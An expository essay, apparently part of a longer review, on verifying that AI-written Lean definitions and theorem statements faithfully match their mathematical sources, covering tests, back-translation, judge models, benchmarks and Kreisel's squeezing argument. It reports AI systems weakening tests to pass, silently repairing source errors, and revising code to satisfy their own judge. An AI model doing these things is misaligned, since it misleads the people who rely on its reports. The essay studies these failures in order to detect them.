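The length of the proof is further evidence that the formal statement is not trivial. In *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, Cureton, Ilin and colleagues explain that the formal proof follows the original published one, with one exception. They found a problem in a published argument for the Unbalanced Group Theorem, one ingredient of the proof, and took another route. Axiom reports 34 noteworthy deviations from the literature in all. If the formal statement were trivial, the agents would hardly have needed to repair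 the literature to prove it. This is weaker evidence about any single entry, because a loose definition of one sporadic group would shorten one branch of the argument, and agents that followed the published plan might never notice.

Nobody seems to have published a check of these definitions since Buzzard's post. Tau Ceti's developers call AI-written definitions "a priori, untrustworthy". They instruct their AI reviewers to look for mistranslated and vacuous statements, and are working on ways to audit long chains of definitions quickly. They expect most of the trust to come later, as further theorems build on the definitions and connect them to other parts of mathematics. Each such theorem is another test, but again only if a wrong definition would fail it.

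Useful material for a check already exists. In June 2019 van Doorn (2019), in *Formal Abstract of the CFSG*, presented an earlier Lean statement of the classification. It includes definitions of the sporadic groups, which one could try to prove equivalent to Tau Ceti's. They had never faced a serious test themselves, because the project allowed this axiom in place of proofs:

```
axiom omitted {P : Prop} : P
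```

It makes every claim provable, including `False`, so a theorem that relies on it is no evidence for any definition. In a November 2024 message in the Zulip Chat Archive (2024), Buzzard wrote that defining the sporadic groups should be easy but proving anything about the definitions would be much harder.

*A constructive ATLAS of finite simple groups in Lean* (Höhn, 2026) constructs 15 of the 26 sporadic groups in Lean and proves that each is simple and has the right number of elements. The other 11, including the Monster, are not yet in the collection. The work appeared on September 25, a month before Axiom's announcement, so it does not check Tau Ceti's definitions. However, because Höhn's M₁₁ is a finite simple group in Lean, Axiom's theorem implies that it matches some entry on Tau Ceti's list. Höhn points out that, given the classification, the number of elements identifies a finite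 simple group, except for some pairs of equal size, none of which includes a sporadic group. Proving that Tau Ceti's M₁₁ is simple and has 7,920 elements would therefore show that it is the right group and has the right label.

### Mistakes in the tests

A test is itself a formal statement with its own dependencies, and it can be wrong in the same ways as a definition. The theorem that Ext is universal uses δ-functors, which are sequences of groups with the right linking maps. Mathlib didn't have δ-functors in 2022, so the team wrote its own definition. A reader who relies on the theorem has to trust that definition too.

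A user can also weaken a test until it passes. Someone who finds that unique factorization fails for the faulty "prime" might restate the theorem as "in exactly one way, apart from order and factors of 1". The words "and factors of 1" look harmless, but they let the faulty definition pass. Instructing an AI agent to make every test succeed encourages this kind of change, so people need to read the tests, which are usually much shorter than the definition, at least as carefully.

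Most concepts have no single familiar theorem that determines them almost completely, as unique factorization does for primes. A user then has only a finite list of tests, and many different definitions will usually pass them all. The definition with four divisors, for example, passes every test on numbers up to 120. More tests narrow the choice, especially if their author picks cases where plausible definitions disagree, but picking those cases requires some idea of how the definition might be wrong.

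Testing a definition is difficult for the person or system that wrote it. An author who believes that 1 is prime will add "1 is prime" to the list of examples, and the faulty definition will pass. Comparing it with a second definition doesn't protect against the error if both come from the same misunderstanding. For example, many people remember a prime as a number n with no divisor strictly between 1 and n. This definition counts both 0 and 1 as prime, so comparing it with the faulty one reveals a disagreement at 0. If the author then restricts the comparison to positive numbers, Lean can prove that the two definitions are equivalent, although both still count 1 as prime.

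Dividing the work among several AI agents doesn't remove this problem. The agents in the project by Gloeckle and colleagues had separate roles, but they all ran on Claude 4.5 Opus and may have made the same mistakes. Tests are more independent when they come from another source, such as the worked exercises in a textbook or a mathematician who hasn't seen the formal definition. Writing the spec first, as Commelin and Topaz do, also helps, because nobody can fit the tests to a definition that doesn't exist yet.

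## Comparing a definition with its source

A test reveals an error only if the test's author chose a claim that the error makes false. A more direct check is to compare the formal definition with its source text, phrase by phrase. A textbook might define a prime as a number greater than 1 whose only divisors are 1 and itself. The line of Lean that counts 1 as prime omits the first condition. A reader who compares the two will find the omission even if they never suspected a problem with the number 1.

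### What a person has to read

The length of a proof hardly affects this work. When Kevin Buzzard tried to compile Anthropic's 13 million lines on Fermat's Last Theorem, his own machine ran out of memory. According to the Xena post, Anthropic then gave him access to one with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes. But compiling is the computer's share of the work, and a correct statement of the theorem fits on one line:

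```
∀ a b c n : Nat, n ≥ 3 → a > 0 → b > 0 → c > 0 → a^n + b^n ≠ c^n
```

Every notion in it is already in Lean or Mathlib, so a reader who knows Lean can compare it with the English in a minute.

The Hodge conjecture is the opposite case. The Lean version that Buzzard describes, submitted to Google DeepMind's collection of formal conjectures, contains no proof. It still needs at least 10,000 lines because Mathlib lacks several notions that the statement uses, such as the cycle class map, which links the geometry of a space to its topology. The amount of reading therefore depends on how many new definitions the statement needs. The classification of finite simple groups falls between the two cases.

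Only some of this code affects what a statement means, and a program can find that part by following references. It starts with the statement and collects every definition used there, then every definition used in those, and so on until it reaches Mathlib. It leaves out proofs, because replacing one valid proof of a lemma with another doesn't change what any statement means. It keeps structure fields, so a reader would still see a claim hidden in a field, such as Goldbach's conjecture in the earlier example `NumberWorld`.

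Lean Compass, part of a tool for browsing Lean projects, does this kind of pruning. Qiu and colleagues cite an example from a project on Brownian motion, a mathematical model of random movement. Lean Compass selects 14 of the 227 nodes in the main theorem's dependency graph for a person to check.

Pruning works less well when a project has to define most of its own terms. Qiu and colleagues used a similar procedure to prepare the cases in their collection. The median case, including its source text, is about 7,300 tokens (the word fragments that language models process), but the longest is 3.3 million. A careful reader can miss an error even in a short selection, as the wrong time index in FormalSLT shows.

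### Translating the definition back

Many mathematicians can't read Lean, but back-translation lets them check a definition written in it. A model that sees only the Lean code describes it in English, and a person or another model compares the description with the source. For the faulty definition of "prime", an accurate description would be "n is prime if every divisor of n is 1 or n". A reader who compares this with the textbook will notice that "greater than 1" is missing.

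Back-translation may produce a description that is more accurate than the code. Given the name `IsPrime`, a model may write the standard definition of a prime, "n is greater than 1, and every divisor of n is 1 or n", instead of describing what the code says. The second translation then restores the condition that the first one lost, so the two English texts agree even though the code is wrong. Wang and colleagues give this as a reason why back-translation often misses errors. One precaution is to replace descriptive names such as `IsPrime` with neutral ones before the model sees the code.

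Models do make such repairs when they translate in the other direction. *FaithformBench* (2026) tests this by introducing mistakes into valid steps of mathematical reasoning and asking eight systems to translate the altered steps into a formal language. A faithful translation would keep the mistake. All the systems specially trained for the task often corrected it silently, and those that translated correct reasoning better did so more often. General-purpose models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2, did so much less.

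A roundtrip check adds another translation, so that a machine can make the comparison. Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett (2026), in *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, describe the procedure:

1. A model translates the source into a formal text, A.
2. Working from A alone, a model describes it in English. Call this description B.
3. Working from B alone, a model writes a new formal text, C.
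4. A solver, a program that decides logical questions, checks whether A and C are equivalent.

The solver never compares anything with the source. It can tell only whether the meaning of A survived the trip through English. As a result, the roundtrip check and the comparison of English texts have different blind spots. Suppose A is the faulty "prime" and the model writes C exactly as B describes it:

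| Description B | Source compared with B | A compared with C |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate: "every divisor of n is 1 or n" | Differ, so the error shows | Agree, so the error passes |
| Repaired: "greater than 1, and every divisor of n is 1 or n" | Agree, so the error passes | Differ at n = 1, so the error shows |

Using both checks covers both rows. They still miss the error if B restores the condition and the model that writes C drops it again, as it did when writing A. Both comparisons then show a match, although the definition is wrong.

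Amrollahi and colleagues tested the roundtrip on 227 rules from Texas traffic and wildlife law, with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 as translators. Before any repairs, A and C were equivalent for between 45 and 67 percent of the rules, depending on the model and the body of law. One of the researchers then compared 25 of Claude's translations with the original rules without knowing the solver's results. Of the 14 that had passed, 13 were faithful and one had a minor fault. Of the 11 that had failed, 8 were faithful and 3 had minor faults. In this small sample, passing was a good sign, but failing was weak evidence of a faulty definition, because the later translations can also go wrong.

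Their larger automatic check was less favorable to translations that passed. A small, older language model compared each rule with its English description B and classified them as unrelated or contradictory in about 16 percent of the cases that passed and 29 percent of those that failed. That model is unreliable on legal language, so the difference between the two figures is more informative than either alone. Lean definitions pose a further obstacle because no solver can decide every equivalence question Lean can express. A person or an AI prover may have to find the proof, and some cases will stay open.

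### Judge models

A judge model compares the source with the Lean code directly and decides whether they mean the same thing. Judges are fast and cheap to run, and most large projects now depend on them, but they sometimes reject faithful translations and accept unfaithful ones. *Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (2026) examined 50 verdicts by Claude Opus 4.5 on logic problems. Some were false alarms about equivalent wordings, such as "not (A or B)" in place of "not A and not B". In six cases the judge missed a subtle error, such as one predicate substituted for another.

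Patel and colleagues built a test called MA-Align to measure how well judges handle graduate mathematics. It consists of 200 definitions and statements that gpt-oss-120b had translated and Lean had accepted, each labeled faithful or unfaithful. They balanced the two labels, so guessing would be right about half the time. The best judge, GPT-5.2, was right on 86 percent of the definitions and 80 percent of the statements. Its prompt included examples from the same textbooks, which probably helped.

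Results on easier material can greatly overstate how well a judge does on harder material. The smaller version of CriticLean, a model trained specifically as a judge, scored 82 and 84 percent on two older tests, but only 68 percent on MA-Align's definitions and 56 percent on MA-Align's statements.

*LeanReviewBench*, by Qiu and colleagues, is closer to reviewing a real library. Its 197 inputs come from 18 Lean projects, and many show the same code before and after a repair. Each input contains a mathematical claim or definition, the Lean code that should express it, and the code's dependencies. GPT-6.1 Sol was the most accurate of six judges, at 0.827. Since 110 of the 197 inputs are unfaithful, a judge that always answered "unfaithful" would score 0.558.

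Accuracy does not distinguish missed errors from false alarms. GPT-6.1 Sol's scores imply that it missed 21 of the 110 unfaithful inputs and raised 12 false alarms. With longer instructions that asked for a step-by-step comparison, it missed only 8 but raised 39 false alarms. The longer instructions would suit a project with enough people to review every rejection.

These scores depend on labels that GPT-6 Astra, another OpenAI model, proposed first. A person decided only the cases where Astra was unsure or its verdict conflicted with the project's history, such as when it approved a version that the developers later repaired. If GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra overlook the same error, the test can count the oversight as a correct answer.

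A correct verdict can also rest on a wrong reason. In one case, the source requires a finite integral domain, a number system in which subtraction is always possible, but the Lean code doesn't require subtraction. GPT-6.1 Sol rejected the code for an unrelated reason. It dismissed the missing subtraction on the mistaken grounds that any finite system meeting the code's conditions could be made into a field, where subtraction is also possible. The numbers 0 and 1, with "or" as addition and "and" as multiplication, meet the conditions, but 1 + x is always 1, so nothing added to 1 gives 0. Anyone who repaired the code based on this explanation would have left the mismatch in place.

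### Finding every defect

In FaithAlign, a test by Feng and colleagues, judges must show where the source and the code diverge. Each of the 460 items includes the relevant parts of the source and the Lean dependencies. Four experts linked phrases in the source to the corresponding pieces of code and labeled each link faithful or unfaithful. In the linear algebra exercise that ProofNet had restricted to complex spaces, for example, an unfaithful link connects the textbook's remark that F stands for the real or complex numbers to the code that allows only complex numbers. A link can also have nothing at one end, as when the code omits a condition.

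The finished set has 4,982 links across 296 items, and 750 of those links are defects. Annotating this set and a companion set of 146 items took about eight person-months, which gives some idea of how much work careful human comparison takes.

Feng and colleagues score the judges by F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of reported defects that are real) and recall (the share of real defects that the judge reports). F1 is low if either is low. GPT-6 Astra did best of the eight models, with a defect F1 of 47.8 percent. It found every defect in only 34.3 percent of the defective items, and in 4.5 percent of the items with two or more defects.

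This is partly due to strict scoring, since a judge loses credit for marking too long or too short a phrase. When Feng and colleagues let one broad answer count for several links, Astra's F1 rose to 55.8 percent, but Astra still found every defect in only 39.2 percent of defective items.

Astra was much better at saying whether an item had any defect, with an accuracy of 93.1 percent averaged over faithful and unfaithful items. The two results are compatible because finding one defect is enough to show that an item is unfaithful. When an item had exactly two defects, Astra found only one of them 68 percent of the time, compared with an expected 48 percent if finding one had no effect on finding the other. It seems that once a model has found a reason to reject an item, it is less likely to report another. Someone who repairs only the reported defects will often leave one behind, and should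 have the repaired version judged again.

The defects that matter most for a library were the hardest to locate. The eight models together failed to locate 94 percent of the defects that lay in the Lean dependencies rather than in the statement itself, even though they were given the faulty code. A judge can therefore reject a statement for a visible fault without reporting a wrong definition that the statement depends on.

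### Sources that leave the meaning open

Sometimes the source doesn't determine what a faithful definition would be. Euclid proves that the angles at the base of an isosceles triangle are equal. A Lean version in FaithAlign requires only that the sides AB and AC have the same length. If "isosceles" means having at least two equal sides, the Lean version is faithful. Euclid's own definition requires exactly two, which makes the Lean version unfaithful because it also covers equilateral triangles. The theorem is true under either definition, so no proof attempt would reveal the difference.

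For such cases Feng and colleagues introduce a third verdict, "undecidable", meaning that the supplied text can be read in ways that lead to different verdicts. (In logic, the word instead describes a problem that no algorithm can settle in general.) They tested it on the 146 companion items after removing the surrounding text and stated assumptions, which left 85 items undecidable.

GPT-6 Astra again did best, but it correctly labeled only 28.2 percent of the undecidable items. Over three runs, it gave 255 verdicts on them: 65 "faithful", 118 "unfaithful" and 72 "undecidable". Claude Opus 5 correctly labeled 2.4 percent. Astra labeled the triangle theorem "faithful" all three times.

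Lack of mathematical knowledge does not explain these results. When Feng and colleagues stated which convention applied, Astra judged the triangle theorem correctly under both. For 52 of the 85 items, it judged both readings correctly in every run, yet still gave a firm verdict in every run when no reading was specified. It did better on a matrix exercise from Serge Lang's algebra textbook. The entries are real numbers in the Lean version but unspecified in the exercise itself, and Astra answered "undecidable" each time. Elsewhere in the book, Lang allows entries from any commutative ring, so the Lean version is too narrow.

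When a judge gives a firm verdict on an undecidable item, it has chosen a reading and graded the code against that reading. If the verdict is "faithful", people who see only the verdict don't learn that there was a choice. The library then has a definition of "isosceles" that nobody decided on, and later theorems depend on it. If the verdict is "unfaithful", an automatic system may rewrite a defensible definition to match the judge's reading. In both cases, asking the author a question, such as whether equilateral triangles should count, would be more useful than giving a grade.

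Many judges are instructed to choose between only two verdicts. *LeanReviewBench*, for example, doesn't let a model abstain. When the source is a textbook, an earlier page often settles an ambiguous meaning, and that page can easily be given to the judge. If the whole source leaves the meaning open, a better judge won't help, because there is no single meaning for the code to match, and someone has to choose one and write the choice down.

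### Errors that the writer and the judge share

A judge is least useful when it misunderstands the source in the same way as the model that wrote the code. Suppose two judges each miss 20 percent of unfaithful definitions. If their errors are independent, only 4 percent of those definitions will get past both. If they miss the same definitions, the figure stays at 20 percent, and the second judge adds only cost and perhaps false alarms. Developers therefore often choose a writer and a judge trained by different companies.

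There is good evidence that a system's own judge can be too lenient. Hirtz, Jafarrahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Sage*, describe a system based on the model Qwen3.6-27B that translates competition problems into Lean, has a judge criticize the result, and revises it. They also had the results graded by Gemma4-31B, which played no part in the revisions. The table gives the share of 300 problems for which the code compiled and the judge approved it:

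| Version of the system | Its own judge | Outside judge |
|---|---|---|
| No revision | 54.7% | 52.7% |
| Revision guided by Lean's error messages | 74.7% | 75.0% |
| Revision guided by error messages and its own judge | 93.7% | 77.3% |

The two judges approved almost the same share until the system began revising its code to satisfy one of them. That judge's approval rate then rose by 19 percentage points and the outside judge's by about 2. Much of the apparent improvement may therefore be specific to that one judge.

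The outside judge isn't neutral, though. In a related experiment, the system had to translate problems of the form "find x" without knowing the answer, and it wrote them as "there is an x such that". Gemma4-31B tended to reject this form, and Hirtz and colleagues attribute 76.8 percent of its rejections to a preference for an explicit answer. The system's own judge matched the verdict of three Lean experts on 71.1 percent of 45 deliberately difficult drafts.

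In the roundtrip study, more rules passed when the system mixed model families, but this is not clear evidence that mixing helps. When A and C disagreed, a model diagnosed which translation was wrong so that the system could redo it. With GPT-5.2 in every role, 124 of 150 traffic rules passed after repairs. When Claude Opus 4.6 took over only the diagnosis, 136 passed. However, GPT-5.2 had blamed the first translation in 84 percent of its initial diagnoses, and this fell to 9 percent when Amrollahi and colleagues stopped instructing it to examine the translations in order. Much of GPT-5.2's weakness at diagnosis therefore came from the wording of its instructions. A rule can also pass without being translated faithfully.

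In *Beyond Compilation*, Zhang and colleagues used two judges from different model families and a model from a third family as a further check. They cite earlier research on language tasks in which panels from several families were less biased than a single judge. Feng and colleagues checked their own data for family bias because OpenAI's and Anthropic's coding tools had suggested some of the phrases that the experts then marked. Models from those two companies had no visible advantage on these items.

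None of these experiments changes the judge's model family while keeping its skill and instructions the same, so they don't isolate the benefit of using a different family. A judge from another family is still a sensible precaution, especially when the writer revises its work in response to the judge. But it doesn't protect against mistakes common in the books and websites that all the companies train their models on, such as defining a prime as a number divisible only by 1 and itself, which wrongly includes 1.

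Adding judges can even make matters worse. Xu, Quan and Freitas (2026), in *Reasoning without Gold Standards*, analyze systems that keep revising a translation until it passes every check. Let c be the share of problems for which such a system returns a correct translation, and w the share for which it returns a wrong one that has passed. Now add a check that wrongly rejects a share f of those correct results and misses a share m of the wrong ones. If the sequence of drafts stays the same, the new share of wrong results, w′, satisfies

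m·w ≤ w′ ≤ w + c·f

With w = 20 percent, c = 70 percent, f = 10 percent and m = 50 percent, w′ lies between 10 and 27 percent. It reaches 27 percent if every rejection is followed by a wrong draft that passes. Xu and colleagues also prove that a correct first draft can be replaced by a wrong one only if a check mistakenly rejects it. So when the system acts on false alarms automatically, they can introduce errors as well as waste a reviewer's time.

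Giving a judge more information may help more than adding another judge. *Definition Grounding in Theory-Level Auto-formalization* (2026) examines 80 machine-written definitions, 50 of them compatible with the later parts of a theory and 30 not. A judge given only the definitions, and deciding by a majority of five votes, removed 21 of the 30 bad ones but also 18 of the 50 good ones. This raised the compatible share from 62.5 to 78 percent. The judge became substantially more accurate when it was also given formal versions of a few basic properties of each concept. Producing these properties and running the judge cost about 11 percent as much as writing the definitions. Compatibility is a weaker requirement than faithfulness, since many theorems about primes also hold for the faulty definition. But a basic property such as "1 is not prime" gives a judge a specific reason to look for the missing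 condition.

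## Whether faithfulness can itself be proved

Tests and judges can make it likely that a definition is faithful, but Lean cannot prove it, because Lean proofs are about formal expressions and the intended notion is not one. Someone who wants to prove that `IsPrime` means what a textbook means by "prime" would first have to write the textbook's notion in Lean, and would then have to ask whether that second definition is faithful. *Asking the Right Question* (2026), an essay on using formal methods to supervise AI, leaves the comparison with the source to people and calls a wrong statement with a valid proof worse than no proof.

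Sometimes no condition on a formal object can capture what the source requires. In a competition problem, the task might be to find all real x with x² = x + 6, and the expected answer is −2 and 3. A Lean version could require a set S that contains exactly the real numbers x for which x² = x + 6. The set of all real x with x² = x + 6 is a valid answer. Hirtz and colleagues point out that the proof in such problems becomes the tautology "P(x) if and only if P(x)". An extra condition on S wouldn't help, because Lean can prove that this set equals {−2, 3}, so whatever is true of one is true of the other. The two answers differ only in their wording, which a person or a separate program has to inspect.

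### A meaning known only to the user

Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages*, build this obstacle into their definitions. They study software specifications, which are formulas that determine what outputs a program may return for each input. A formula is sound if it allows only the input–output pairs the user intends, complete if it allows all of them, and correct if it is both. The faulty "prime" is complete, because it covers every prime, but unsound, because it also covers 1. No program can check correctness in this sense, since the intended pairs are "known only to the user".

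A solver can still check whether two formulas are equivalent, so one could ask a model for many translations and accept the most common meaning. This fails when the model repeats the same mistake too often. In one task, the correct answer is the last position in a list where a number is smaller than the one before it, or −1 if there is no such position. Of 30 translations by Qwen3.6-Flash, 5 were correct and 8 shared an error that allowed −1 even when such a position existed, so a vote would choose the error.

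Dai and colleagues try to make shared mistakes less likely by having the model write in two languages. The model first writes ten specifications in an ordinary logical language. A program cuts these formulas into pieces in two different ways, and each set of pieces becomes the vocabulary of a small new language. Both languages can express all ten formulas, but no formula has the same structure in both. The model then writes ten specifications in each language, and the method accepts a specification only if a solver proves it equivalent to one from the other language.

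The solver proves that the two specifications agree. Their correctness still has to be judged from evidence, which Dai and colleagues collected on programming tasks. They counted a specification as correct if it allowed the right outputs and rejected the outputs of a set of buggy programs. The table gives the share of accepted specifications that were correct on LiveCodeBench, the harder of their two collections.

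| Model | Two languages | Vote | Roundtrip check |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 50.4% | 26.4% | 10.8% |
| Qwen3.6-Flash, no reasoning | 55.6% | 43.7% | 32.6% |
| Qwen3.6-Flash, with reasoning | 63.9% | 57.9% | 41.1% |

The method did better than the alternatives with every model, but more than a third of the specifications it accepted were wrong. It also accepted a specification for only 8.8 percent of the tasks, compared with 48.8 percent for voting. Accepting so few was largely justified, because the models' first attempts included a correct specification for only 13 percent of the tasks. Using different languages made shared mistakes less common, with two wrong specifications equivalent 5.7 percent of the time, compared with 10.1 percent when both were in the same language.

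A proof that two translations disagree is more conclusive than a proof that they agree. If the source has a single intended meaning and the translations are not equivalent, at least one must be unfaithful. In one task, a program has to decide whether a word or any rotation of it occurs inside another word, but the description doesn't cover the case where the word to look for is empty. Eight of ten specifications in one language required the answer "false" for that case, while all ten in the other language required "true". The solver can prove that the specifications conflict, but the user has to decide which answer is right.

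### An impossibility theorem

Bastounis and colleagues go further and argue that faithful translation by AI is "harder than any computational problem". Their theorem generalizes the textbook example in which Lean gave a nonexistent number the default value 0. The setting has three parts:

1. A program lists all polynomials with integer coefficients in the variables n, x₁, …, x_k, where k is at least 9. Call them p₀, p₁, p₂ and so on.
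2. For each polynomial p_e, let n_e be the least natural number n for which the equation p_e(n, x₁, …, x_k) = 0 has no solution in natural numbers.
3. A textbook picks some e, defines n_e this way, and makes an easy claim about the number 1/(n_e + 1).

The number n_e exists for some polynomials but not for others. The equation 2x₁ − n = 0 has a solution for n = 0 but not for n = 1, so its n_e is 1. The equation x₁ + x₂ − n = 0 has a solution for every n, so it has no n_e. Bastounis and colleagues require a trustworthy translator to translate the passage if n_e exists and otherwise to report that no translation is possible. A translator that is right about every polynomial on the list must therefore decide, for every e, whether n_e exists.

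The proof that nothing can do this relies on Hilbert's tenth problem. In 1900 David Hilbert asked for a method that decides whether any given polynomial equation with integer coefficients has a solution in whole numbers. Yuri Matiyasevich showed in 1970, building on work by Martin Davis, Hilary Putnam and Julia Robinson, that there is no such method. The reason is that polynomial equations can imitate computer programs. Number all programs, and there is a single polynomial q for which

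q(e, n, x₁, …, x₉) = 0

has a solution exactly when program e eventually halts on input n. Now fix a program, which turns q into one of the polynomials on the list. The equation has no solution for a given n exactly when the program runs forever on that input. So the least such n exists exactly when the program runs forever on at least one input. Anyone with a perfect translator could use it to find out whether any program halts on all its inputs.

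That question is harder than the halting problem, which asks whether a program halts on one given input. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program solves the halting problem in every case. Even an oracle, a hypothetical device that does solve it in every case, would not be enough to answer the harder question. One could ask the oracle about input 0, then 1, then 2, and so on. If the program runs forever on input 1,000, this search finds such an input after at most 1,001 questions. But if the program halts on every input, the search never ends, so it never establishes that n_e doesn't exist. The oracle can't determine whether the search will end, because it answers questions only about ordinary programs, and the search uses the oracle. Standard results in computability theory rule out every other strategy too.

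Bastounis and colleagues then replace "has no solution" with more complicated conditions, which alternate between "for every" and "there is". Each added alternation puts the problem beyond a stronger oracle, such as one that answers halting questions about programs that use the original oracle. No oracle in this sequence is strong enough for all the conditions, which is precisely what "harder than any computational problem" means.

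### What the theorem leaves possible

No one seems to have published a reply to the theorem. The mathematics is sound, but the conclusion about translation is weaker than the slogan suggests.

The theorem rules out a single procedure that is right about infinitely many polynomials. It doesn't show how often real textbooks contain such definitions, and many cases are easy, like the two equations above. It also assumes, as the paper's appendix states, that the translator must always give an answer. A translator that may answer "I don't know" can be right every time it gives a translation. For example, it could translate the passage only after finding a proof that n_e exists, as Mathlib's `Nat.find` requires. Such a translator would be useful if it rarely abstained on real texts, and the theorem gives no reason to expect that it would abstain often.

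The theorem gives no reason to prefer a human translator to an AI system, because people face the same limit. A mathematician who defines n_e as "the least n such that" something holds is expected to show that such an n exists, and no fixed method will work for every polynomial.

The most serious doubt is whether the problem concerns meaning at all. Bastounis and colleagues call the uncertainty about n_e an ambiguity, but the passage doesn't have two readings, as Euclid's "isosceles" did. Its meaning is clear, and what we may not know is a mathematical fact. A translator could leave that fact open by turning existence into a hypothesis:

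```
theorem identity (n₀ : Nat) (h : IsLeast {n : Nat | NoSolution n} n₀)
    (r : Rat) (hr : r = 1 / (n₀ + 1)) :
    (r + 1)^2 = r^2 + 2*r + 1 := by ring
```

In words, the theorem is that if n₀ is the least number for which the equation has no solution, and r is 1/(n₀ + 1), then the identity holds. This can be proved for every polynomial on the list without deciding whether n₀ exists. If n₀ doesn't exist, the theorem is vacuous, but no default value replaces the missing number.

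One could object that the textbook asserts the identity outright, so a conditional version claims less. A stricter translator can meet this objection by stating the author's assumption separately:

```
theorem exists_n₀ : ∃ n : Nat, NoSolution n := sorry
```

If the assumption is false, a faithful translation of it is false too. The `sorry` marks a missing proof, which the author has to supply. The undecidable part is then proving the text correct, and it was already known that no program can do that in general. Bastounis and colleagues are right that verifying the whole passage requires the missing proof, but a reader can understand what the passage means without it.

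The paper also quotes Lean users who examined Meta's translations of 26 textbooks, and their reports are more worrying than the theorem. Jack McCarthy looked at a book for which Meta reported a success rate of 56 percent and could not find a single target statement without a fatal error. Brian Nugent found that the successes in algebraic geometry, about 60 percent of the book, were exactly the items already in Mathlib. These findings are far worse than those of the expert review of Stanley's notes on combinatorics, and they suggest that Meta's judge models were much too lenient on some subjects. But undecidability doesn't explain the failures, since experts who read the code found them quickly.

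### The Navier–Stokes paper and its Lean code

Even a valid Lean proof of a faithfully stated theorem does not show that the argument in the accompanying paper is correct. Bastounis and colleagues illustrate this with the claim that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. They gave the model GPT-6 Astra Ultra an incorrect proof, which factors the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)², and asked for a Lean version. The model returned a valid Lean proof that used the correct factorization, (x − 1)²(x + 1). Requiring an AI system to keep revising until Lean accepts its proof encourages such repairs.

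OpenAI's paper on the Navier–Stokes equations is a much larger case. Its Lean code uses m + 5 derivatives in an estimate where the paper uses m + 4, and Bastounis and colleagues trace this to a difference in the proofs. Both proofs add up infinitely many terms, one for each pair of whole numbers. The terms shrink like the inverse third power of the pair's distance from zero in the paper, and like the inverse fourth power in the Lean code. Both sums are finite, but the faster decrease requires an extra derivative.

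Bastounis and colleagues also found a larger discrepancy in the part of the paper showing that two solutions with certain properties must have the same velocity. The paper bounds a term involving pressure by a measure of how much the two velocities differ. The Lean bound also depends on how sharply that difference changes from place to place, and is derived through a different chain of inequalities. Neither bound can simply replace the other, though the Lean version is stronger in one respect, because it holds at every moment and the paper's holds only at almost every moment. When the researchers pointed GPT-6 Astra Ultra to each passage and asked about discrepancies, it reported both discrepancies within three and a half minutes.

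These findings concern the written argument, but Bastounis and colleagues make no claim about whether that argument is correct. They accept that the Lean code shows the theorem to be true. Anyone using the estimate with m + 4 derivatives in later work still has to check the paper's proof of it.

Even when a Lean theorem is true and its statement matches the official text of a problem, mathematicians can still disagree about whether that text expresses the question they wanted answered. According to OpenAI's *NavierStokesAndEuler*, the documentation for the code, Lean has checked two results, one for fluid in all of space and one for a fluid that repeats periodically. In both, there are smooth starting conditions and a smooth outside force for which no smooth solution lasts forever. (For all of space, the result only rules out solutions with bounded energy.) These are alternatives (C) and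 (D) in the official description of the prize problem. Alternatives (A) and (B), which would have settled the problem the other way, concern a fluid without an outside force. Howlett's *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?*, in Scientific American, reports that the proof seems eligible for the prize only through a "controversial loophole".

### Kreisel's squeezing argument

The best case for proving a formal definition faithful comes from logic. In *Informal Rigour and Completeness Proofs* (1967), the logician Georg Kreisel considered validity. A sentence is valid if it is true whatever its non-logical words refer to, as with "if every F is a G, and a is an F, then a is a G". Textbooks make this precise by defining a valid sentence as one that is true in every structure. A structure consists of a collection of objects and an interpretation of the words F, G and a in that collection.

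The textbook definition requires the collection to be a set. But set theorists also talk about all sets at once, and there are too many of them to form a set. Kreisel saw that a sentence could therefore conceivably be true in every structure the textbooks allow and yet false about the universe of all sets. The textbook definition would then count the sentence as valid although it isn't.

Kreisel showed that this cannot happen in first-order logic, where "every" and "some" range over individual things but not over their properties. The argument uses another formal notion, derivability, which means that a sentence follows from a fixed list of axioms by fixed rules. It has three steps:

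1. Every derivable sentence is valid, because the axioms are valid and the rules never lead from valid sentences to one that isn't.
2. Every valid sentence is true in all structures built on sets, because a sentence that is true under every interpretation is true under these.
3. Every sentence that is true in all structures built on sets is derivable. This is the completeness theorem, which Kurt Gödel proved in 1929.

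The steps form a circle, so the same sentences are derivable, valid, and true in all structures built on sets. The intended notion, validity, lies between two formal notions that coincide, so it coincides with them too.

Of the three steps, only the completeness theorem relates one formal notion to another, and people have proved it in several proof assistants. No kernel can check the other two, because they involve validity in the intended sense. But they are much easier to accept than the conclusion. A reader has to judge a short list of axioms and rules and grant that structures built on sets are among the possible interpretations, without having to compare validity as a whole with a technical definition.

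Intuitionists would still reject a step of the argument, because they don't accept the general principle that every claim is either true or false, and so don't accept all the axioms of classical logic as valid. The philosopher Peter Smith argued in *Squeezing Arguments* (2011) that the notion Kreisel captures is already a refined one, truth under every interpretation, rather than the looser everyday idea of what follows from what. If Smith is right, the notion had already been made partly exact before the argument began.

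The same pattern can help with ordinary definitions. Suppose a user is sure that every number above 1 with no divisor strictly between 1 and itself is prime, and that if a prime divides a product, it divides one of the factors. Lean can't prove that every number with this product property meets the first condition, because 0 and 1 have the property too. The user therefore still has to decide about those two numbers, but no others. If the user excludes both, the proof goes through, and the first condition defines exactly the numbers the user means by "prime".

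The squeeze is only as reliable as the informal judgments. If the user wrongly judges that 1 is prime, both conditions can include 1, and Lean can still prove that they agree.

### The Church–Turing thesis

Computability looks like another good candidate for a squeeze. In the intended sense, a function is computable if a person with unlimited time and paper could work out its values by following an algorithm, a fixed list of simple instructions. The formal definition uses Turing machines, simple imaginary computers that read and write symbols on a tape. A function f is computable in the formal sense if there is a Turing machine that, given any n on its tape, halts with f(n) on the tape. The Church–Turing thesis is the claim that the two senses cover the same functions. Nesterov (2026) calls it a philosophical statement in *Can AI truly prove anything?* and knows of no seriously proposed counterexample.

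Half of the squeezing argument is easy, because a person could compute whatever a Turing machine computes by carrying out its instructions by hand. The other half needs a formal condition that every algorithm clearly meets, and a proof that a Turing machine can compute whatever meets it. Kreisel could use the textbook definition of validity as his condition, but for computability somebody has to devise one.

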